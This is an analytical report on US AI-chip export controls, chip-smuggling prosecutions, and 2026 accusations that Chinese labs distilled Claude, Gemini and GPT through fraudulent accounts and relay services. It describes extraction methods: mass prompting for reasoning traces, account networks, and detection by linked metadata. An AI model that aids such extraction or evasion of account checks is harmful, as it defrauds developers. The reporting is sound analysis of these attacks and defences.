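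In November 2022, Chinese customs officers stopped a woman crossing from Macau into the mainland city of Zhuhai with 202 processors and nine smartphones under a fake baby bump, according to Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* (2022). She claimed to be five or six months pregnant but looked further along. Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly* identified the processors as Intel's Alder Lake, which are used in ordinary personal computers.

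This woman was probably not evading US export controls. Chinese officers caught her, and China has no reason to enforce American restrictions on its own imports. Bloomberg noted that smugglers usually bring iPhones into the mainland to avoid import taxes, and that a chip shortage had created an underground market since 2020. *China Customs Woman Smuggle Intel CPUs Fake Pregnancy*, a post on the gadget blog TechEBlog, attributed her motive to import taxes and explicitly ruled out the US controls, but gave no source.

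Hong Kong Customs (2023) found the lobsters on 28 April 2023 after stopping a private car leaving for the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau. The driver had declared the car empty, but officers found 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 "computer display cards" in the boot, together worth about HK$600,000 (roughly $76,500). The lobsters were undeclared too, so they were also contraband and not just a hiding place for the electronics.

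The cards appeared in customs photographs to be old entry-level Nvidia Quadros, probably the K2200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster*. The K2200 has 4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on an H100. The cards were worth less than $1,100 each on average, even if they accounted for the shipment's entire value.

Anthropic's words "processors" and "GPUs" were therefore accurate, but it was wrong to say that the smugglers had been evading export controls, which neither case shows. Combs traced both stories to Anthropic's footnotes and concluded that the parts were far less powerful than AI chips.

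### Nvidia's reply and the interests on both sides

Nvidia responded within two days. A spokesperson said American firms should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about people smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in the ways Anthropic had described. The company also objected to attempts to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*).

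Nvidia's reply was itself misleading. The two seizures were real, and TechSpot pointed out that photographs of both hauls exist. Nvidia was right only that nobody had shown AI servers being smuggled under a false belly. Its remark about tall tales targeted the weakest sentence in Anthropic's submission and did not address the shell companies or the $390 million Singapore case. In its response, Anthropic did not mention the lobsters and referred instead to the "well-documented issue of shell companies, smuggling, and other illegal loopholes".

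Both companies had money at stake. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia claims, Chinese smugglers have used live lobsters* suggested that Anthropic wanted a ready supply of chips in the United States with fewer competitors pushing up the price. Anthropic's comment to the Commerce Department supports this reading. The company wrote that a chip shortage was holding back American developers, that demand would keep exceeding supply, and that there would not be enough chips and power equipment to build both at home and abroad in the near term. A cap on foreign purchases would then have left more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic. The rule would also have slowed its Chinese competitors.

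Anthropic also took a risk by supporting the rule. It runs its models partly on Nvidia hardware, so it was publicly opposing a supplier's interests during a shortage. Amazon, one of its main investors, provides it with cloud computing and designs its own AI chips. Limits on Nvidia's exports might help Amazon as a buyer of chips, but caps on foreign data centres could hurt its overseas cloud business. Microsoft, another cloud provider, opposed the rule. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft announced that they would invest in Anthropic, with Nvidia investing up to $10 billion, so Anthropic now has financial ties to its opponents in this dispute.

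Nvidia shipped a million H20 chips to China in 2024, worth $12 billion, according to figures in Anthropic's comment. The Diffusion Rule threatened its sales in many more countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the rule would force the company to "retreat from the rest of the world", and that the Chinese chip maker Huawei would take its place.

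Huang's warning about Huawei is a serious objection even though it suits Nvidia. If customers in Tier 2 countries switched to Chinese chips, the rule would help the industry it was meant to hold back. Anthropic replied that Huawei's chips were inefficient and hard to make in quantity. Another objection was the burden on honest buyers. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the rule "poorly calibrated" and said it would affect many mainstream computing projects. Even good evidence of smuggling cannot settle whether a worldwide licensing system is worth these drawbacks.

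### What prosecutors have found since

American prosecutors have since described a trade in AI chips far larger than what would fit in a car boot. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) compared four federal cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026.

| Case | Goods | Alleged method | Amount named by prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s exported; agents stopped another 50 H200s | A company with a property firm's name, shipping through Malaysia and Thailand | $3.89 million in payments from China |
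| Hao Global, near Houston | H100s and H200s | A shell company that labelled the chips "adapter modules" | $160 million in chips, including attempted exports |
| Super Micro | Servers with B200s and H200s | Sales to an intermediary in Southeast Asia, with false documents | $510 million in servers that reached China |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | Servers with Nvidia chips | Shipments through Kuala Lumpur | $300 million in servers |

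The defendants in the Super Micro case include Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the charges in March 2026. Prosecutors say the defendants set out dummy servers to fool inspectors who came to check that the real ones were still there. The case also weakens Nvidia's point about large and heavy electronics, since smugglers can send racks of servers as ordinary freight if the paperwork names a false buyer.

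On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department expanded that case to include Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive. It alleges that he financed servers for the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and its customers, and arranged for the servers to go on to China. According to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026), this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. The indictment does not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part.

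These cases support Anthropic's general account of shell companies in third countries, but they support its remedy less clearly. If prosecutors are right about Super Micro, the intermediary bought $2.5 billion of servers, more than sixty times the value of the largest order that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed without a licence. The rule would have given officials a chance to examine the buyer first, unless it had split up its orders. The 400 chips in the Tampa case would have fallen well below the limit, which is an argument for lowering it, as Anthropic wanted. But Hao Global allegedly mislabelled its chips, and a smuggler who does that will not apply for a licence. Stopping that kind of smuggling takes inspections and investigators, so Anthropic's request for enforcement money addresses it better than the tier system does.

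An independent analysis was more favourable to the rule. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the rule, combined with a second one on chip factories, would close most of the loopholes through third countries. Companies outside China would no longer have nearly unrestricted access to advanced AI chips. The rule never took effect, so nobody can say how well it would have worked.

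The total amount of smuggling remains uncertain. Dennis adds up the four cases to about $974 million, enough to buy around 41,000 H100s at $23,500 each. That is 6% of the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China through 2025. In the Super Micro case, Dennis writes that the intermediary forwarded only $510 million, while Fox News reported that the defendants allegedly diverted the full $2.5 billion to China. Using the higher figure would raise the share to about 19%.

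The comparison is rough because servers cost more than bare chips and newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. The list of cases is also incomplete. For example, the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three other people who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips to send through Thailand. Even so, the gap is so wide that either prosecutors have caught only a small part of the trade or Epoch's estimate is too high. Either way, the known cases are large enough to show that Anthropic was right to call smuggling a serious problem.

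Huang has now conceded that smuggling occurs, telling the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). His admission is stronger evidence than the news stories Anthropic had collected, because he was under oath and it hurt his own company.

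Jensen Huang did not accept that Nvidia was to blame. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Oreskovic reports that he told senators the leaks probably came from his "customer's customer's customer". Nvidia had nonetheless been worried enough about Megaspeed to put it on a do-not-ship list. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* that a Republican senator wants the Commerce Department to release letters that would show what Nvidia had been told.

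Anthropic, which stood to gain from stricter export controls, raised the issue of chip smuggling but could cite only press reports. Nvidia was better placed to detect smuggling because it knows who its customers are and can ask to inspect their equipment, which Anthropic cannot do. But Nvidia stood to lose sales from stricter controls, and in 2025 it publicly ridiculed the subject of smuggling.

### Chip policy since the submissions

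In April 2025, the government restricted the H20, which was one of Anthropic's March requests. Members of Congress and others were asking for the same thing, so it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic's submission made any difference. In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the government would let it resume H20 sales to China.

The administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and issued new guidance in its place. Officials warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a buyer would use chips to train AI models, according to Reed Smith. They also required exporters to check buyers more carefully. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS promised a replacement rule but gave no date or details.

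This moved much of the work of catching smugglers from the government to the sellers. Officials would have reviewed large orders from most countries in advance under the Diffusion Rule, whereas under the guidance companies have to spot suspicious customers themselves and refuse to sell to them. The later prosecutions suggest this safeguard was weak, particularly if a founder of the company that made the servers took part in the scheme, as alleged.

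The switch to case-by-case licensing in January 2026 also allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers. That chip appears in three of the four prosecutions that Dennis describes. Legal sales might reduce the demand for smuggled chips, but they would also give Chinese developers the computing power that Anthropic wants to deny them.

Policy has since begun to tighten again. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres addresses remote access, which Anthropic raised in its April 2025 comment, but it does so through licences for exporters rather than agreements between governments.

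Congress is considering stricter limits on chip exports. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing condemned them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (IANS, 2026) reported that by November, allegations about Huang and a former Megaspeed executive with whom he had a relationship had added to the pressure from both parties. On 3 December, the day Huang testified, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the three measures.

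The most important of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) explains that these chips are one generation ahead of the H200. The Act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, was still urging the Senate to pass it a few days later. He said the hearing with Huang had "made the case", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The Megaspeed affair thus prompted the immediate push for the bills, and journalists, investigators and Nvidia's chief executive provided the facts about it.

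Anthropic has kept asking for tighter export controls. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed much of it but called strict export controls a crucial next step. A year later, its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, put the American lead over China at six to nine months (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By then Anthropic was arguing for chip controls mainly with reports of distillation, for which it had evidence in its own customer records.

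## What did Anthropic and Google report about the copying of their models in 2026?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude and published figures from its customer records. In June, it gave two senators larger figures for a campaign it attributed to people linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce group. Google also reported copying in February 2026 but named no company.

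### Google's report of 12 February

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and regularly publishes its findings, released its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's memo to the House China committee. The report covers the last quarter of 2025 and is mostly about phishing and malware, but it also describes "frequent model extraction attacks" on Gemini by researchers and private companies around the world. Model extraction is the group's name for distillation without permission. Google called such attacks "a type of corporate espionage" in a short announcement, *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026).

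In the one example the team described in detail, someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its full reasoning traces, which users normally see only in summary. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks. Google inferred that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

Google wrote that its systems recognised the campaign "in real time" and protected the traces. It did not disclose how many of the prompts Gemini answered before the defences took effect. CNAS, using a method of Lambert's, estimated that the campaign was equivalent to 1 billion to 2.5 billion tokens. That is 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per prompt, which is probably too high if Google did withhold the traces, since traces can be much longer than answers.

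Elsewhere in its report, Google linked particular hacking groups to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but it did not link the copying to any country. It had seen no direct attacks on its models by the state-backed groups it tracks. Android Authority reported that Google declined to name suspects. Google may not have known who was responsible, or it may have had reasons not to say.

Google's February report did not identify who was behind the copying, but others soon blamed particular countries or companies. eWeek's *Hackers Try to Clone Google's Gemini With 100,000+ AI Probes* tied it to North Korea, Russia and China, apparently because Google had named those countries in connection with other kinds of hacking. At a hearing in April, Moolenaar said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had "all verified" copying by Chinese labs, according to Asia Times. Mahmood told the same hearing that Google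 was among the companies that had accused Chinese developers. CNAS acknowledged in June that Google had not identified anyone, but later in the same paper counted Google among the companies that had attributed campaigns to "particular Chinese entities". Google may have told officials more in private, but its February report supports none of these attributions.

Google addressed its findings to businesses that run their own AI models and might face similar attempts, rather than accusing the Chinese developers that it, OpenAI and Anthropic all compete with. Such an accusation could have helped Google, but it also had a commercial reason to publicise the threat to businesses, because it sells them security services. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) noted that Google was assessing threats to its own products and had cast itself as "the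 victim and the hero".

### Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

On 23 February, Anthropic gave a much more specific account in a post on its website. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models) and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fox News presented the findings as an exclusive in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. The next day, a House subcommittee questioned the official in charge of export enforcement about sales of Nvidia chips to China, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

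The table shows what Anthropic reported about each developer. The shares are approximate because Anthropic gave only minimum figures. Metadata here means the data attached to a request, not its text.

| Developer | Exchanges | Share of total | What it sought from Claude | Anthropic's stated grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning; grading of answers; safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
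| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision; later, reasoning traces | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Coding; use and coordination of software tools | Metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges but received much of the attention. Bloomberg's headline, *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026), listed it first and left out Moonshot, which had more than twenty times as many exchanges. Tom's Hardware's headline, *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of industrial-scale copying*, did not mention Moonshot or MiniMax. DeepSeek was by far the best known of the three, and Anthropic had listed it first.

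The imbalance also affects a comparison by CNAS. Lambert estimated that 16 million exchanges would contain 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS wrote that even a third of this amount would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the data DeepSeek used to teach R1 to imitate good answers, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. An equal split would give each of the three developers 8 to 21 times that much. But if all three developers' exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek's 0.9% would be only 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens, less than it had already used for R1, while MiniMax's share would be at least 118 billion.

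A small collection can still be useful if a developer chooses it well or uses it for grading, as Anthropic reported DeepSeek did. DeepSeek also asked for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. The requests are some evidence that the customer was Chinese, since few developers elsewhere would need such material, but they don't establish which company it was, since many Chinese companies would need it.

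Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The switch is weak evidence of copying on its own, because ordinary customers also want the newest model. Anthropic wrote that it had gained a view of the campaign "from data generation through to model launch", but did not say how long it let the accounts run after detecting them. Watching suspicious accounts can help a company find the rest of a network, but it also lets those accounts collect more data.

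Anthropic gave no dates for any of the three campaigns, so outsiders cannot calculate a daily rate or find out how long the company had known about the copying before it told anyone. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed published its story.

### How companies detect and attribute copying

A single request rarely reveals distillation. The sample prompt that Anthropic published asks for a careful analysis of some data with the reasoning shown, a request that thousands of honest customers might make. Anthropic became suspicious because it received variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

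Detection therefore depends on finding accounts that are linked. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic saw identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. These are good evidence that one operator was behind many accounts, but they do not identify the operator.

Anthropic relied mainly on metadata to identify who was behind the copying. If it correctly traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, that is strong evidence against them but weaker evidence against the company, because a few researchers could generate 150,000 exchanges without instructions from management. The match with senior staff at Moonshot makes it more likely that the company decided to do the copying. Anthropic mentioned no individuals at MiniMax. It compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans, but a company that releases models often will have a launch close to almost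 any date.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions and that industry partners had, "in some cases", seen the same actors on their own platforms. It did not name the partners or the cases.

Resellers make copying harder to measure and attribute. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. If these accounts are among the 24,000, they are more than four-fifths of the total. Anthropic did not explain how it separated the two kinds of traffic, so the 16 million exchanges may include some from people who were not copying anything.

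The average of roughly 690 exchanges per account also combines very different figures for the three developers. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which works out to between 3,400 and 34,000 exchanges per account. The other two developers must have averaged fewer than 600.

Anthropic could also have undercounted. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and CNAS notes that Amazon promises not to share customers' inputs or the models' outputs with the models' developers. Anthropic may therefore see little of any copying that takes place there, and it reported that the fraudulent networks used outside cloud platforms.

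### The June letter about Alibaba

On 10 June, ahead of a hearing on AI, Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Banking Committee. It told them that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The figures come from Reuters' account of the letter, published by AsiaOne as *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). White House officials also received the accusation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

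The public learned of the letter from the press two weeks later. The Financial Times reported on it on 24 June, according to RANE's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of more distillation attacks* (2026), and Reuters and Bloomberg also saw copies. None of these accounts identifies who supplied the letter. Anthropic declined to discuss the specifics, although it had published similar details about three other companies in February.

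Unlike the February post, the letter gave dates, so it is possible to work out a rate:

- Counting both the first and last day, the campaign lasted 45 days, which gives about 640,000 exchanges a day, or more than seven a second.
- Each account handled about 1,150 exchanges on average, two-thirds more than in February.
- If every account was active throughout, each one sent about 26 requests a day.

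A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send 26 requests in a day, so a company that checks accounts one by one can miss copying on this scale. The whole campaign was about 1.7 times as large as the three February campaigns combined.

Anthropic also moved quickly, writing to the senators five days after the last exchange it had counted and seven weeks after the first. OpenAI, by comparison, may have taken up to seven months to give Congress a written accusation against DeepSeek.

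Anthropic's public case against Alibaba is much weaker than its February case. "Affiliated" operators could be Alibaba employees, contractors or a reseller working on its behalf, and press accounts of the letter don't describe how Anthropic linked them to the company. The accounts do list the targeted skills, software engineering and carrying out long tasks with little supervision, but many developers want those, so they do little to identify the customer. The senators' staff could have asked for more evidence, but it is not publicly known whether they did.

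Anthropic also mentioned that the Pentagon had put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies, a step taken two days earlier. Alibaba is challenging the listing in court. The listing made the accusation more serious for a committee concerned with national security, but it has no bearing on whether Alibaba copied Claude. Anthropic also told the senators that the campaign took place after the White House condemned distillation in April. CNAS dates the White House memo to 23 April, so this is true of all but the campaign's first day.

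The publicity carried risks for Anthropic, which was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. In *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, Osmonbekov (2026) interviewed Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings. Ritter thought the episode could make Anthropic look strategically important, but that worries about its future profits would probably matter more to investors. The company therefore had some reason to prefer a letter to a public post. Anthropic dated the letter two days before the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to its newest models, though The Next Web saw the letter as an attempt to keep the copying separate from Anthropic's dispute with the department.

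Alibaba did not comment, and its American shares fell by more than 3% on the day of the news. A company may stay silent even if it did nothing wrong, because any detailed answer could be used against it in court or in a sanctions case. The Chinese government replied in July, after US officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build its new K3. In its reply, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry said that the US accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies have themselves distilled Chinese models. It did not address the accounts or exchanges that Anthropic had counted. US officials had also given few details. Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) quotes the White House technology official Michael Kratsios as saying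 only that "we have information" about the copying.

### Millions of closed accounts

On 15 July Chhabra told the Aspen Security Forum, a national security conference, that "virtually all" of China's leading labs were distilling American models. Seth reported that he also said Anthropic was closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week" that helped them. That figure is hard to reconcile with the enforcement statistics on the company's Transparency Hub web page, where Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts for all reasons between January and June, an average of about 440,000 a week.

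Both figures could be right if closures rose steeply in June or July. Chhabra may also have counted accounts that Anthropic blocked during registration, which the published total might leave out. He cannot have meant millions of accounts as busy as those in the Alibaba case, because at 1,150 exchanges each, 2 million accounts would produce 2.3 billion exchanges every week, 80 times the total for the entire Alibaba campaign. Most of the closed accounts must have done little or nothing before Anthropic shut them down.

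The number of closures is therefore a poor measure of copying. It depends more on how easily someone can create accounts with software, and so on Anthropic's checks as well as the people evading them. Some closures are also mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, more than one in ten of those appealed. It does not report how many of these customers it had suspected of distillation.

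### The companies' own account checks

Google revealed almost nothing about its own checks in February. It said the copiers used "legitimate API access" and emphasised that its defences had worked. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gave a little more detail about the problem across the industry, reporting that attackers were registering accounts automatically and exploiting free trials to get anonymous access to the best models. In its summary of these findings, the group gave no number for Gemini and admitted no particular failure.

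Anthropic was more open in its February post. It wrote that the fraudulent accounts most often came through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and that it had strengthened verification for all three. Such programmes are meant to make access easy for people a company wants as users. Toner told the Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Anthropic did not say how strict its checks had been before, or whether anyone inside the company had warned that they were too loose. It disclosed the weakness only in the section on its response, after it had started to fix the problem.

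The Alibaba campaign began two months after that post. Either the fraudulent accounts got past the stronger checks, or they were older accounts that Anthropic missed when it investigated the first three campaigns. Press reports on the letter include Anthropic's count of almost 25,000 accounts but don't explain how they got in.

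## How well do the copying claims stand up?

The American accusations combine three claims, and the strength of the evidence varies between them. There is good evidence that someone collected answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on a large scale and against the developers' terms. The evidence that particular Chinese companies were responsible is weaker, and outsiders can check little of it. Nobody has publicly shown that distillation explains why Chinese models are so strong.

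### Did the copying take place?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each described large-scale copying on their own systems, and Microsoft reportedly noticed suspicious traffic to OpenAI before OpenAI did. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Her judgement is not independent confirmation, because she relied on the reports by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for evidence of the copying. She was not speaking for the developers, however, and much of her testimony urged Congress to make them disclose more.

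The size of the campaigns is less certain than their existence. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, takes the accusations seriously and wants to protect the American lead. Yet its October 2026 paper, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, described Anthropic's figures as "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts". The paper also cautioned that the existence of a "transfer station", a relay service that resells access to American models and hides the customer's identity, does not prove that every customer is distilling.

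Even traffic that comes from a Chinese laboratory may have more than one purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some laboratories had silently passed their own customers' requests on to Claude, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a story in The Hacker News. A laboratory that does this may keep the answers for training, or it may just want to give its customers better service than its own model can.

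Chinese officials reject the accusations but say little about the traffic. The Chinese embassy called the White House's April memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. On 9 September China's commerce ministry called the latest American claims groundless and without legal basis, according to Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry's spokesperson also called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The spokesperson was defending the practice more than denying the accusations, and in the remarks that Chen and Li report, did not address whether any particular company had trained on Claude's or ChatGPT's answers.

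### The joint advisory of September 2026

The ministry was replying to an advisory that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI had published the day before. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets, and wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, Beijing's leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

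The agencies could know things the developers do not, because the NSA intercepts foreign communications and the FBI can compel companies to hand over records. In April Toner had urged the FBI and the intelligence agencies to use their powers to find out whether Chinese companies were coordinating their distillation, and whether emails or memos set out plans for it. Such documents would be far better evidence of who was responsible than patterns in an American company's logs.

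The agencies have not disclosed any evidence they may have for the copying claims. Their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot cite only DeepSeek's own technical report, and only for V3's training cost. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* highlights the level of detail, which includes the models each company allegedly targeted and how it disguised its requests. The Global Times complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. Both descriptions are fair, because the agencies describe the alleged copying in detail without giving sources for it.

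Some details suggest that the agencies had information from outside the developers' own logs. Anthropic and OpenAI can each see only the use of their own services, so the agencies must at least have combined records from several companies. They also describe "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks", which the Chinese companies supposedly use to notice when an American developer has started to tamper with its answers. An American developer would have trouble seeing such a system. Some of the skills that DeepSeek allegedly targeted have odd names, such as "functional creation optimization", which could come from a translated document or from loose drafting.

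Other signs suggest that the agencies relied heavily on the developers. Anthropic says it passes indicators of distillation to the authorities, and within days of the advisory it published its own accusations against seven laboratories, including at least four of the six the agencies accused. WaterISAC, the water industry's security group, picked out fraudulent accounts, hidden origins and abnormal usage as the behaviour to watch for in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). AI developers look for the same signs in their own records. The agencies probably had some evidence of their own, but outsiders cannot tell which accusations depend on it. If an attribution came from Anthropic, the agencies' endorsement shows that they found it credible, but it is not independent evidence.

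On 30 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate logs, so the claim gains some support if both companies traced distillation to Moonshot in their own logs. That support is weaker because OpenAI named Moonshot only after Anthropic, the White House and the three agencies had done so.

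### The agencies' dates

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The claim cannot be right as written, because DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and at least nine of the twelve American models came out after R1.

| American models on the DeepSeek list | Released | Available for the original V3 and R1? | For the last R1 update (28 May 2025)? | For V3.2 (December 2025)? |
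|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 or April 2025, depending on which model the agencies meant | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Nano" (presumably GPT-4.1 nano) | April 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | February to April 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | No | Only for six days | Yes |
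| Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | July and August 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | No | No | Yes |

Later versions of DeepSeek's models resolve part of the timing problem. The company kept updating V3 throughout 2025, and V3.2 could have benefited from every model on the list. But DeepSeek last updated R1 more than two months before GPT-5 came out and four months before Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later versions also don't explain how DeepSeek could have used Sonnet 4.5 by "mid-2025", when Anthropic had not yet released it.

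The passage on MiniMax contains a similar slip. The agencies wrote that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2. But MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and followed it with M2.1 in December. The most likely explanation is that the agencies used "V3", "R1" and "M2" loosely for whole families of models, and dated the end of DeepSeek's campaign too early.

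Because of these mistakes, the agencies add little to what is known about the original R1, the model that started the dispute, though the mistakes do not clear DeepSeek. At most three of the listed models existed when DeepSeek released R1, and the list leaves out o1, the first of the reasoning models that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of replicating.

### An open-weight model among the targets

The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as a free download in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the software and has no clause against training a competing model. In a separate usage policy, OpenAI asks users to obey the law. If Moonshot downloaded GPT-oss-20b and trained on its answers, the licence allowed it. Academics such as Rawat and colleagues, whose work on detecting distillation appears below, have also trained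 small models on the output of the larger GPT-oss-120b.

So the list may show which American models Moonshot used for any training purpose. It cannot be a list of violations, even though the agencies introduced it as part of a "distillation campaign" against American companies.

The entry also gives a clue to the agencies' sources. OpenAI cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers, so the agencies must have learned about GPT-oss-20b in some other way, perhaps from a cloud service that hosts the model, from intelligence about Moonshot or from something Moonshot published.

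### DeepSeek's account of its training data

DeepSeek gave its explanation in a supplement to its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which graded the company's openness, quotes the main passage. DeepSeek wrote that it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data. It said it had noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it accepted that the base model might have learned from them indirectly.

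That is a plausible reason for V3 to have called itself ChatGPT, but the denial that follows is narrow. DeepSeek wrote that it "did not intentionally include" synthetic data from OpenAI during the "cooldown", the last part of pre-training. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. OpenAI's letter to Congress was mainly about reasoning outputs, grading and data filtering, which matter most in the later stages of training.

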